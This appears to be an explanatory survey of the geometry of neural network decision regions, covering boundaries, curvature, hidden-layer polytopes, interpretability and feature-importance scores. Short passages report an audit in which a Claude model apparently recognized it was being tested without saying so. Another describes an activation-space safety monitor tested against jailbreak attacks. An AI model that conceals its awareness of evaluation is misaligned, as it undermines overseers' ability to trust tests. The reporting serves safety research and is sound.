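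Shapley values are slow to compute. The house-number map, with almost 100,000 images, took about 21 hours, and the CIFAR-4 map took about five. A map from 10,000 house-number images took about three hours and was just as accurate, at 86.2%.

The house-number map had several separate areas for the digits 3 and 7. Some areas contained bright digits on dark backgrounds, and others contained the reverse. So the researchers trained a new network after applying a filter to the 3s and 7s that removes brightness and keeps only edges. Accuracy rose by 1.3%, twice the gain that an earlier team had reported from filtering every digit.

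That gain may not carry over to practical use, because whether an image is filtered depends on its true class, which is unknown for a new image. If the researchers also used the true class to choose which test images to filter, the filter alone would reveal that a digit was a 3 or a 7, and some of the gain could come from that.

### DeepView and LCIP

DeepView uses the classifier's outputs to place images near each other, so changing the classifier changes the shape of the surface as well as its colors. Its surface closely follows the path from one data point to the next, whereas the surfaces of DBM and SDBM are smoother and pass further from the data. DeepView therefore mainly shows what a classifier does between known images. It is about as slow as ShapDBM but is the only one of these methods that researchers have used on all of CIFAR-10.

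*LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets the user move the surface. A projection keeps only two numbers per image, so LCIP learns 16 more that describe what the projection lost, such as handwriting style. The user picks a place on the map and a target image, then moves a slider to pull the nearby part of the surface towards the target. The colors change to show the classifier's predictions there.

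Sweeping the slider raised the intrinsic dimension of the covered space from about 2 to about 3. More targets would raise it further, but each slider position still gives only one surface, and the user has to guess where to look. Wang and colleagues have shown LCIP's decision maps only for artificial data with three features.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Researchers can avoid projections by measuring the boundary around individual images. The distance from an input to the decision boundary is the length of the smallest change to the input that alters the answer. In the worked network, the nearest boundary point to p = (0.9, 0.5) is 0.15 away, directly to the left, and the nearest to q = (0.7, 0.1) is about 0.07 away, along a diagonal.

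The distance applies only to the most sensitive direction. At q, lowering x1 alone takes a change of 0.1, and raising both inputs by the same amount never changes the answer. Paiton and colleagues therefore measured how many independent directions lead to a nearby boundary. For each image, they took these steps:

1. Search for the shortest change that makes the network give a different answer.
2. Search for the shortest such change at right angles to the first. Continue in this way, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones, until there are 50.
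3. Choose 100 random directions that mix the ones already found, and use a binary search to locate the boundary along each. This shows whether the boundary stays close between the original directions.

At p, this procedure would find only one direction. A second direction would have to be vertical, but the whole line x1 = 0.9 is in class A. The same happens near any single flat boundary, because the shortest route to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and every direction at right angles to that route runs parallel to the boundary. To find many directions, the boundary must curve around the image or have several pieces nearby.

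Paiton and colleagues tested two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, on CIFAR-10. They compared an ordinary version of each with an adversarially trained version, whose training data also included images altered to fool the network. They used 100 test images, ten from each class, and found all 50 directions for each image. The table shows how accuracy fell for one pair of networks as the images moved along the first and tenth directions.

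| Length of the change | Ordinary, 1st direction | Ordinary, 10th | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3% | 95.3% | 90.8% | 90.8% |
| 0.1 | 51.4% | 83.8% | 86.3% | 90.8% |
| 0.25 | 1.9% | 10.5% | 79.9% | 90.8% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 65.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 36.3% | 73.6% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% | 17.3% |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over them, moves each number by about 0.0045, or roughly one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. For the ordinary network, a change this small altered nearly every answer along the first direction and most answers along the tenth. The changes were still hard to see at the 50th direction, but for the adversarially trained network they became noticeable at around the 20th.

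The distance grew slowly and smoothly as more directions were added, and the boundary usually stayed close between them. This is evidence against two older explanations, that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets and that they lie where the boundary has sharp spikes. But in a few cases, the boundary was much further away between the directions than along them.

The true distances may be smaller than the measured ones, because the search can miss a shorter change. A verifier instead guarantees that the boundary is no closer than a certain distance. But Paiton and colleagues also left out random directions in which the boundary lay outside the valid range of pixel values. For the ordinary network, this could exclude up to 60% of the directions, so the averages describe the closer parts of the boundary. The researchers stopped at 50 directions, less than 2% of the 3,072 that an image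 has, because of the computing time.

The results for handwritten digits were less striking. The search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images, and it took a much larger change to alter the classifier's answer than it did for photographs. Many digit pixels are already black or white, which leaves little room for changes within the valid range.

#### Cross-sections without distortion

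Paiton and colleagues also drew flat cross-sections through the images. Each contains one of the directions they had found and the direction in which the sampled boundary was furthest away. Because the cross-section is a plane, the picture has the same scale everywhere and preserves right angles, so readers can measure distances on it, which they cannot do on a decision map. However, each cross-section covers only the surroundings of one image and leaves out most of the 3,072 dimensions.

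### Measuring how the boundary curves

Curvature describes how quickly a surface bends. On the boundary between classes i and j, the difference between their scores, F = f_i − f_j, is zero. At each point, the gradient of F gives the direction at right angles to the boundary, called the normal. As one moves along the boundary, the normal turns only where the boundary bends.

The shape operator records this turning. It takes a direction v along the boundary and returns

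S(v) = −(the rate at which the normal, scaled to length 1, changes in direction v).

Its eigenvectors are the directions of greatest, least and intermediate bending, and its eigenvalues, called principal curvatures, measure the bending in those directions. A sphere of radius r has principal curvatures of magnitude 1/r in every direction. The decision boundary for CIFAR-10 images has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, and their average is the mean curvature. Paiton and colleagues call the mean curvature positive where the boundary curves towards the image and negative where it curves away.

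They also measured curvature in a chosen subset of directions, using the restricted operator PSPᵀ, where the rows of the matrix P are those directions.

Curvature is hard to measure on the decision boundary of a ReLU network. In the worked example, the boundary has three straight pieces with zero curvature, joined at two corners where it turns by 45 degrees and the curvature is undefined. Paiton and colleagues therefore trained networks with ELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, and measured curvature around 50 images, in up to ten directions each.

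They tested their formula and two earlier ones on spheres, where the correct curvatures are known, and only theirs was accurate. The comparison is unfair to one of the earlier formulas, which Poole and colleagues published in 2016. That formula works in the full input space, which has one more dimension than the boundary, and its average error in each test is exactly what one extra curvature of zero would produce. Its other curvatures were therefore probably right.

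Every boundary point had both positive and negative principal curvatures, so the boundary bent towards the image in some directions and away from it in others. The boundary curved more near adversarial examples than midway between two test images. It also curved more in the directions found by the search than in random ones. In ordinary networks, the mean curvature near an image tended to be negative.

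### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the images and made it flatter, especially near them. In the table above, a change of length 0.5 along the first direction altered every answer of the ordinary network, but the adversarially trained network still had an accuracy of 65.4%. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 95.3% to 90.8%.

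Architecture mattered much less. The ordinary ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70 had nearly the same distances. Among the adversarially trained models, the WideResNet-70 had larger distances than the ResNet-50, but the gap was small compared with the effect of adversarial training. The two architectures are similar, so this does not show that a very different design, such as a transformer, would have the same boundary.

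Adversarial training also changed which classes lay near an image. Paiton and colleagues recorded the class across the boundary in each direction, then computed the entropy of these classes, which is higher when the mix is more even. Entropy rose for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 (from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer, for example) but only six in WideResNet-70. They conclude that after adversarial training, the classes near an image are less related to it in meaning.

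The changes looked more meaningful for the adversarially trained network, though. To make it classify a ship as a car, the search added shapes like wheels, while a change too faint to notice was enough for the ordinary network.

### Estimating the size of the boundary

A complicated boundary is larger than a simple one. Its size is a length in two dimensions, an area in three, and a volume in higher dimensions. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) estimates this size by sampling, using a formula that Hermann Weyl published in 1939. For a small distance ε, the points within ε of a surface fill a volume of about 2ε times the size of the surface.

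The boundary of the network in the worked example is about 1.21 long. The points within ε = 0.01 of it fill about 2 × 0.01 × 1.21 = 0.024 of the unit square. If 2.4% of random points lie that close to the boundary, one can estimate its length as 0.024 / (2 × 0.01) = 1.2 without drawing it.

For an image classifier, the program tests each random point with a fast adversarial attack, which changes every pixel by ε in the direction that most increases the network's error. If the network's classification changes, the point counts as close to the boundary. The attack sometimes misses a nearby boundary, so the estimate tends to be too low. Burfitt and colleagues used 100,000 samples, and the number needed does not depend on the number of pixels.

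They measured the boundary around the training images and around points on the boundary between training images of different classes. A third measurement, over the whole input space, was too noisy to use. They then varied dropout, which ignores a random share of the units at each training step, and trained ten networks at each setting. In convolutional networks, the boundary near the training images was smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy.

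| Convolutional networks | Dropout with the smallest boundary near training images | Dropout with the best test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, first training method | 0.5, the highest tested | 0.5 |
| Digits, second training method | 0.3 | about 0.4 |
| Clothing | about 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

In the networks Burfitt and colleagues studied, the boundary between the classes generally grew as dropout increased, even while accuracy was rising. Their summary that boundary volume is inversely proportional to accuracy is therefore too broad.

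Fully connected networks showed no consistent pattern. On clothing images, accuracy was highest where the boundary between classes was largest. On photographs, three small peaks in accuracy coincided with three low points in the same measurement. The researchers conclude that the best networks occur at a turning point of one measurement or the other. Noisy results will often contain such a match by chance, because there are two measurements and both high and low points count.

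### Counting pieces along a line

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) use a simpler measure of complexity in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*. They draw a straight line between two random training images, count the stretches where the predicted class stays the same, and average the count over many lines.

They trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, varying the learning rate, batch size and weight decay. Networks with fewer stretches had a smaller generalization gap, the difference between their error on training images and on test images. The correlation was 0.98 within each kind of network and 0.93 across all three. Larger learning rates and smaller batches both led to fewer stretches.

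The count may therefore help someone choose between networks. Unlike the size of the weights, it stays the same when someone rescales the weights without changing the network's answers. But the experiment does not show that fewer stretches cause a smaller gap, because the training settings may affect both.

The count is also not the number of separate decision regions, because stretches that are separate on the line may join away from it. In the worked network, the two stretches of class A on the line x1 = 0.6 join in this way.

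### Whether decision regions are connected

A region is connected if a path inside it can join any two of its points. Small networks can have disconnected regions. For example, Melnik and Pollack found 28 separate regions in a stock-market network. The regions of large image classifiers, however, seem to be connected.

*Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reports a search that found a path within the class between every tested pair of images with the same predicted class. A blend of two such images stayed in the class about 80% of the time, but a blend of five or more usually did not. The regions therefore appeared connected but were far from convex.

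*Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) reports a similar pattern for images of ships. Of the straight lines between correctly classified ships, 89% stayed in the class. Chains of such lines connected every pair of ships, and even the least connected ship had direct lines to 220 others. This shows that the ships are connected, but not that the region is star-shaped, as the paper calls it. A star-shaped region must have a single point that straight lines within the region can connect to every other point.

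*On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* cites a theorem by Nguyen and colleagues (2018) that every decision region is connected under certain conditions. One condition is that each unit's activation function is strictly increasing. ReLU is flat below zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks.

#### Looking for holes

A connected region can still have a hole through it, like a ring. To look for such holes, Swaminathan and Akgün joined four images of one class in a loop of paths within that class, then tried to fill the loop with a surface that also stays in the class. A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can be filled this way.

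The program starts with a surface made by simply blending the four images and checks the predicted class at many points on it. Wherever it finds another class, it divides the surface into four smaller patches and moves any misclassified inner corners back into the right class. It accepts a patch if every checked point has the right class, or if all four corners do and differ by no more than half a brightness level per pixel.

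The program filled all 6,000 loops tested, 1,000 on each of six classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The plain blend was enough for 6.5% of the loops in one classifier and 41.5% in another. In an artificial region with a known hole, the program correctly failed to fill loops around the hole, unless the hole was too small for the program's resolution.

Training seems to make loops easier to fill. The program filled all 2,000 loops for networks trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, but only 877 of 1,520 for networks with random weights. An untrained network assigns nearly every image to the same class, so the researchers had to adjust its scores to get a variety of classes. This adjustment may account for some of the difference.

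These results do not rule out small pockets of other classes inside a region. A ball with a hollow center is simply connected, because a surface that fills a loop can bend around the hollow. A surface in image space has far more room to bend, so a region could contain many such pockets and still pass the test. The points on the surface also don't have to look like photographs or even have valid pixel values.

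### From the whole model to a single answer

These measurements are most useful for comparing models. They can show that one training method keeps the boundary further from real images than another, or that a setting produces a more fragmented network. A developer can use these comparisons without knowing why the network classified a particular image as it did.

These measurements don't explain why a network assigns a particular input to a class, because two networks can have the same measurements but classify that input differently. For example, if we swap x1 and x2 in the worked network, we reflect the picture across the diagonal. The boundary is still 1.21 long, with the same corners and curvature, and class A still fills 31% of the square in one connected piece. But p and q, which were both in class A, are now in class B.

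For a single image, the distance to the decision boundary shows how easily the network's answer could change, and the class on the other side shows what it might become. For an ordinary photograph classifier, though, the smallest change that alters the answer is a faint adjustment spread over many pixels. This shows that the answer is fragile, but a person looking at the adjustment would not learn which visible parts of the photograph led to it.

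## Regions inside hidden layers and in language models

Regions in the input space show which answer a network gives but not how it computes that answer. For example, a network with three hidden units can produce the same scores as the worked network everywhere in the unit square:

score A = 2 × ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) − 1

At p = (0.9, 0.5), both units of the worked network are on. In the new network, the last two units are off at p, and the score of 0.8 comes from x1 alone. Both networks have the same decision boundary and the same four triangles, so a description of those regions can't be used to distinguish the two networks.

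Researchers can study the steps in between by applying the same geometry to a hidden layer. They treat the layer's outputs, or activations, as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and treat the later layers as a network that takes this point as input. In the example network, this space is the plane of h1 and h2, and the straight line h1 + h2 = 0.5 separates the classes.

### The polytope lens

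Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's internal parts compute its answers. Most researchers in this field describe networks in terms of neurons (hidden units) or directions (weighted combinations of neurons). *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) argued that both choices have serious flaws and proposed also using the polytopes of a hidden layer's space.

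They objected to neurons because many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responded to dog noses and metal poles. Another, in the language model GPT2-Medium, responded to commas in lists, adjectives such as "small" and "tired", and some prepositions.

Directions avoid some of this, but a network may represent more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so a signal along one also appears weakly along others. ReLU can remove this interference when it is too weak to switch a unit on, but the effect of a direction then depends on which units are on. Scaling up a layer's activations would not change the answer of a purely linear network, but in InceptionV1 it changed the answer for a photograph of a cougar to cheetah.

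Within one polytope, the later layers apply a single formula, so each direction has a fixed effect. Neighboring polytopes usually have similar formulas because they differ in only one unit. Black and colleagues therefore suggested that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes and tested three predictions.

They first predicted that a polysemantic direction passes through several regions that each have a single meaning. They ran a clustering algorithm on activations from InceptionV1 and GPT2-small and looked at the images or text in each cluster. Most clusters had one theme, such as a kind of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. When the algorithm received only the activation patterns, the clusters still had clear themes, including one that contained "http" and "https".

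This evidence is weaker than it seems, because nearby activations tend to have similar meanings whether or not polytopes matter. Black and colleagues found that most of the 64 directions they extracted from one layer of GPT2-small also had a single meaning, which a strict version of their theory would not predict.

Next, they predicted that polytope boundaries are denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. To measure density, they counted the units whose states differed between two images and divided by the distance between the two activations. Density was slightly higher between classes. The difference was larger in layers closer to the output and absent in an untrained network.

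Finally, they predicted that scaling an activation changes the answer where boundaries are dense, but this was only partly true. Boundaries were densest about halfway between an activation and zero. When they scaled activations up instead, the answer often changed in places with few boundaries. The dense band also appeared along random directions, so it doesn't mark the limits of any particular feature.

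Black and colleagues were unsure whether polytopes were worth the extra complexity. One drawback is that an activation belongs to only one cluster, although a picture may contain a dog, a fence and grass. Every such combination would need its own cluster, while directions can be added together.

### Regions larger than polytopes

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found much larger regions in language models. Most language models are transformers, in which each position in the text has a list of numbers, the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. The researchers replaced one prompt's activation after the first layer with a blend of that activation and a second prompt's. They shifted the blend from the first prompt to the second over 50 evenly spaced values and measured how far the model's final activation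 moved.

One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words with "in" in place of "very". The output barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Tests on 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts showed that the jump was sharper in larger models and after more training, and that it was absent in untrained models.

Hundreds or thousands of the last layer's gates, which control how much each hidden unit passes on, changed sign between the two ends of such a path. Yet the path typically crossed only one boundary between stable regions, so these regions appear to be far larger than polytopes. This fits the idea that features are groups of polytopes, but suggests that most individual polytope boundaries have little effect on the output.

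For similar prompts, the output changed at a steady rate, which Janiak and colleagues interpret as a sign that both prompts lie in the same stable region. But the output of untrained models also changes at a steady rate, and the researchers conclude that those models have no stable regions. A steady rate alone therefore can't show that two prompts share a region. Several other model families gave similar results, but Gemma did not.

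Another line of work asks whether the activations for one concept form a convex region. *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a score for this:

1. Compute the activation of every data point in a layer, and link each point to its ten nearest neighbors.
2. For every pair of points in the same class, find the shortest path along these links.
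3. Calculate the share of points on the path that belong to the class, and average over all pairs.

In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) found approximately convex regions in models of images, audio, text, human activity and medical images. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) generally made the regions more convex. Convexity before fine-tuning also helped predict how well the model performed afterwards.

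The worked network shows how a hidden layer can make a region convex. The points (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1) are in class A, but their midpoint in the input space is in class B. The hidden layer maps the two points to (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), whose midpoint, (0.3, 0.3), is in class A.

The convexity score uses only data points, so it would miss a pocket of another class that contained no data.

### Directions and neurons reconsidered

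A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that researchers train on a model's activations to find features. It converts each activation into a long code in which most entries are 0, then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each nonzero entry. *SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) showed that common types of sparse autoencoder are also piecewise affine. The set of nonzero entries acts as an activation pattern, and each set has its own convex region.

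One type, TopK, keeps only the K largest entries. Before this selection, entry i is w_i · x + b_i, where w_i is a list of weights and b_i a bias. Expanding the squared distance gives

‖x − w_i‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 w_i · x + ‖w_i‖².

The largest entries therefore belong to the weight vectors closest to x, after a fixed correction for each i. The regions form a power diagram, which divides a space according to the nearest centers, with a fixed correction for each center.

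Budd and colleagues also proved that an autoencoder could be more accurate if it used a separate set of directions in each region. But an entry in the code would then mean something different in each region. A sparse autoencoder uses the same vectors in every region, which keeps their meanings fixed but loses some accuracy. Black and colleagues faced the same choice between local and global directions.

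A recent result supports using global directions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved a tool that uses a linear map to read out the concepts represented in a layer. They fitted a separate map to each cluster of activations and combined the maps into one, mostly by discarding clusters that gave poor results. The combined map revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original tool. They describe the work as preliminary, and other changes to the tool may explain some of the gain.

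The case against neurons is now disputed too. Black and colleagues' example of a polysemantic image neuron came from one of the last layers of InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata blames the confusing neurons in those layers on flaws in the architecture. With ordinary improvements and no change in model size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis.

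Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also found that short descriptions can capture what neurons do, in the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron in a Llama model adds "John" in prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in unrelated prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

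However, readable neurons don't make a model simple. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

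If most neurons do each respond to a single feature, Black and colleagues lose one of their main arguments for polytopes. Their argument about scaling activations still holds, because a network is nonlinear even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

### Comparison with mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability seeks features, the concepts that a network represents, and circuits, the connected parts that compute a particular behavior. Its results differ from those of region-based methods in most respects:

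| | Regions in the input space | Features and circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | Proof for every input in a stated set, if the method is exact or uses a verifier | Usually none; the evidence comes from experiments on chosen inputs |
| Scope | All inputs in the region, but often only near one example | One behavior or concept, often across many prompts |
| Mechanism | Not described | The main subject |
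| Readability | Precise, but often hundreds of pixels or inequalities | Short descriptions, which may be wrong or incomplete |
| Scale | Mostly small networks, when the method gives proofs | Large language models, but only parts of their behavior |

Mechanistic interpretability has not produced a complete account of a large model either. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has shifted away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components. It now focuses more on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned behavior that does not show up in a model's written reasoning. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe a similar change in Google DeepMind's team in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

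In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so. Anyone can read these descriptions, but a description may be false even when the activation is rebuilt successfully, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

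### Combining proofs with mechanisms

Knowing how a network works can shorten a proof about it. For example, a program could prove that the network in the worked example answers A whenever x1 is above 0.75 by checking each of the three triangles that this strip touches. Someone who knows that x2 cancels when the network adds its hidden units needs only one step, which is to show that score A is at least 2x1 − 1.

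Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this idea to small transformers that find the largest number in a list. They proved lower bounds on the models' accuracy using different amounts of mechanistic understanding. Proofs that used more understanding needed less computation, and a bound close to the true accuracy was a sign that the explanation behind it was faithful. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

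The transformers had only one layer and none of the ordinary hidden units that larger models contain. Gross and colleagues identify small, unstructured errors as a key obstacle, because a proof must assume the worst case for every error the explanation leaves out, and these errors compound. The proofs also led to no qualitatively new insights about the models.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses a verifier to find circuits. Researchers usually test a circuit by fixing the activations of all other parts of the network, then comparing the circuit's outputs with the full network's on sample inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead prove that the outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance for every input in a continuous region. They place a copy of the circuit beside the full network, give both the same input and use the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the difference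 between their outputs.

At q = (0.7, 0.1) in the worked network, h1 alone is a circuit. If each input may change by up to 0.1, h2 stays at 0, so removing it changes nothing. With changes of up to 0.2, h2 can reach 0.2, and the circuit fails for any tolerance below 0.2.

A second guarantee covers the fixed activations. For a set of reference inputs, the circuit must give nearly the same output whichever activations the other parts are fixed at, as long as some input in the region produces them.

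Researchers prefer small circuits, but "minimal" can have several meanings. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has six parts and two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of parts equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Part v1 equals x2, v2 and v3 both equal x1, v4 and v5 both equal 1 when the inputs differ and 0 otherwise, and v6 is always 0. Because v2 cancels v3 and v4 cancels v5, the output always equals x2.

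| Kind of minimal circuit | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one particular part breaks it | v1 to v5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | v1, v2, v3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or group of parts breaks it | v2, v4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No working circuit has fewer parts | v1 |

The locally minimal circuit still contains two unnecessary parts, v2 and v3. Removing either one breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves v1, which works alone. An abductive explanation doesn't have this problem, because fixing more features can never break its guarantee. But adding parts to a circuit can break it, so a single pass that removes parts one by one may not reach a locally minimal circuit. Repeated passes reach one, but the number of verifier calls can grow with the square of the number of parts.

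On several image classifiers, these circuits stayed faithful across whole regions of inputs, while tiny changes to the input could make circuits found by sampling unfaithful. The proof covers only the circuit's outputs, so a person can still misread what its parts represent.

### Why language models are harder

A language model's input is a sequence of discrete tokens, so a box of slightly altered inputs has no obvious meaning. Listing every input is also impractical, since the OLMo models that Janiak and colleagues tested have a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, which allows about 10^47 prompts of ten tokens. Activations vary continuously, which is one reason to look for regions in activation space instead.

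Transformers don't divide their activation space into exact polytopes. Their attention layers combine information from different positions by multiplying activations, so fixing which units are on doesn't leave an affine formula. Many models also replace ReLU with smooth functions, which have no sharp switching point. Black and colleagues listed both problems as open questions.

A long answer from a language model has no single decision boundary. The model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary and adds it to the input for the next one. Whether the finished answer is harmful or correct depends on the whole sequence, not on a tie between two scores.

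These problems are smaller if the model must answer with one of two labels. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models a prompt with labeled points, each described by two numbers, and asked for the label of a new point. They repeated this for a 50 × 50 grid of new points to map each model's answers.

The experiments covered models with 1.3 to 13 billion parameters, as well as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Even with 128 examples that a straight line could separate, every model's map had scattered patches of the wrong label. More examples raised accuracy but did not remove the patches. Changing the order of the examples or the names of the labels also changed the map, although the points stayed the same, so the boundary depends on the prompt as well as the model.

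Fine-tuning the attention layers or the token embedding layer on 1,000 other classification tasks made the boundaries smoother. The open models ran with reduced numerical precision, and reducing it further changed the answers in areas where a model's predictions were uncertain. All these models are at least two years old, so the maps are poor evidence of how current models behave.

### Safe regions in activation space

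*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a polytope to control a language model. Chen, As and Krause collect the model's activations for texts labeled safe or unsafe and train a small layer of ReLU units that turns each activation into a list of features f. They then learn a set of inequalities, φ_k · f ≤ ξ_k, where φ_k is a list of weights and ξ_k a threshold. These inequalities define the polytope, and an activation counts as safe only if its features satisfy them all.

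The region is a polytope in terms of the features, but its sides can bend in the original activation space, just as the network's boundary in the worked example bends in the input space.

Before the model produces each token, the method, called SaP, checks whether the activation lies in the safe region. If not, SaP searches for a small change that moves the activation inside. Chen and colleagues tested SaP against nine ways of tricking a model into giving harmful answers.

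| Model | Successful attacks without SaP | With SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. An ordinary neural network classified Llama2-7B's activations more accurately than the polytope (97% compared with 91%), but gave weaker protection when used to adjust them. SaP often made Ministral-8B's answers to attacks incoherent, so some of that model's improvement may come from useless answers rather than safe ones.

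Although the training examples were labeled only "safe" or "unsafe", some sides of the polytope specialized in particular kinds of harm. One responded most strongly to bullying, another to sexual content and a third to kidnapping. Many other sides remained inactive during training, and protection stopped improving at about 20 to 30 sides.

The polytope differs from a proven explanation because its sides come from labeled examples. A program can verify that an activation satisfies every inequality, but this doesn't prove that the resulting text is harmless. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a rigorous theory of when the method works.

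A follow-up, *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026), tests whether flat sides are the best choice. With features from a sparse autoencoder, it found that the learned boundaries converged to just two planes, which suggests a simple linear description may be enough for that task.

*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) appears to conflict with this result. It compared activations for mathematics problems and harmful prompts and found that both vary along many of the same directions, with no separate subspace for safety. Both results can be right, because two groups of points can spread out in the same directions and still lie on opposite sides of a plane.

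## Comparison with feature-importance scores, and what people can use

Feature-importance methods explain a prediction by giving each input feature a score. They work on almost any model, usually take seconds, and are much more widely used than regions. The scores rank the features, which a region doesn't do, but users can't tell from them which other inputs get the same prediction. The two kinds of explanation can seem to contradict each other even when both are correct about the same prediction.

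### Scoring the features of the worked network

The gradient lists how fast the output changes as each feature rises. Inside a linear region, it consists of the coefficients of that region's formula, so the gradient of A's margin over B is (2, 0) at p = (0.9, 0.5) and (1, −1) at q = (0.7, 0.1). It is reliable only where that formula applies. At (0.9, 0.05), for example, no change to x2 alone gives class B. Extrapolating from the margin of 0.35 and the gradient of (1, −1) wrongly predicts that raising x2 by 0.35 would change the answer, because the formula changes once x2 passes 0.1.

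LIME runs the network on random variations of an input, gives the closest ones the most weight and fits a linear formula to the results. With variations very close to q, the formula's coefficients match the gradient. If LIME weighted the whole unit square evenly, it would give x1 a coefficient of 1 and x2 a coefficient of 0, because increasing x2 lowers score A in one half of the square as much as it raises the score in the other.

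Integrated gradients compares the input x with a baseline x′ that the user chooses, such as a black image. The method follows the straight line from the baseline to the input and averages the gradient along it:

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂F/∂x_i along the line),

where F is the output and i the feature. The results for all features add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline. On the way from (0, 0) to p, h1 is on throughout and h2 switches on 5/7 of the way. The gradient of score A is (1, −1) before that point and (2, 0) after it, which gives:

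- x1: 0.9 × (5/7 × 1 + 2/7 × 2) ≈ 1.157
- x2: 0.5 × (5/7 × (−1) + 2/7 × 0) ≈ −0.357

These add up to 0.8, which is score A at p. (Score A at the baseline is 0.)

Lloyd Shapley introduced Shapley values to game theory in the 1950s as a way to divide a game's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the features are the players. For a set S of features, v(S) is the network's average output when the features in S keep their values and the others take values from some background data. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in v when that feature joins the set, taken over all possible orders of joining. With d features there are 2^d sets, so SHAP, the standard tool, estimates the values from samples.

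Two features can be added in only two orders, so each Shapley value is the average of two changes in v. For p, with the whole square as background, v is 0.333 for the empty set, 0.81 for x1 alone, 0.25 for x2 alone and 0.8 for both. The Shapley value of x1 is the average of 0.81 − 0.333 and 0.8 − 0.25, or 0.513. The same calculation gives −0.047 for x2.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that changing the background data changes the quantity that SHAP estimates. At q, x2 gets −0.05 if the only background point is (0, 0), but 0.093 if the background is the whole square. The sign changes because higher values of x2 count against class A, and q's value of 0.1 is higher than 0 but lower than the values in most of the square.

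| Method | x1 at p | x2 at p | x1 at q | x2 at q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the margin | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| LIME, even weight on the whole square | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 1.157 | −0.357 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
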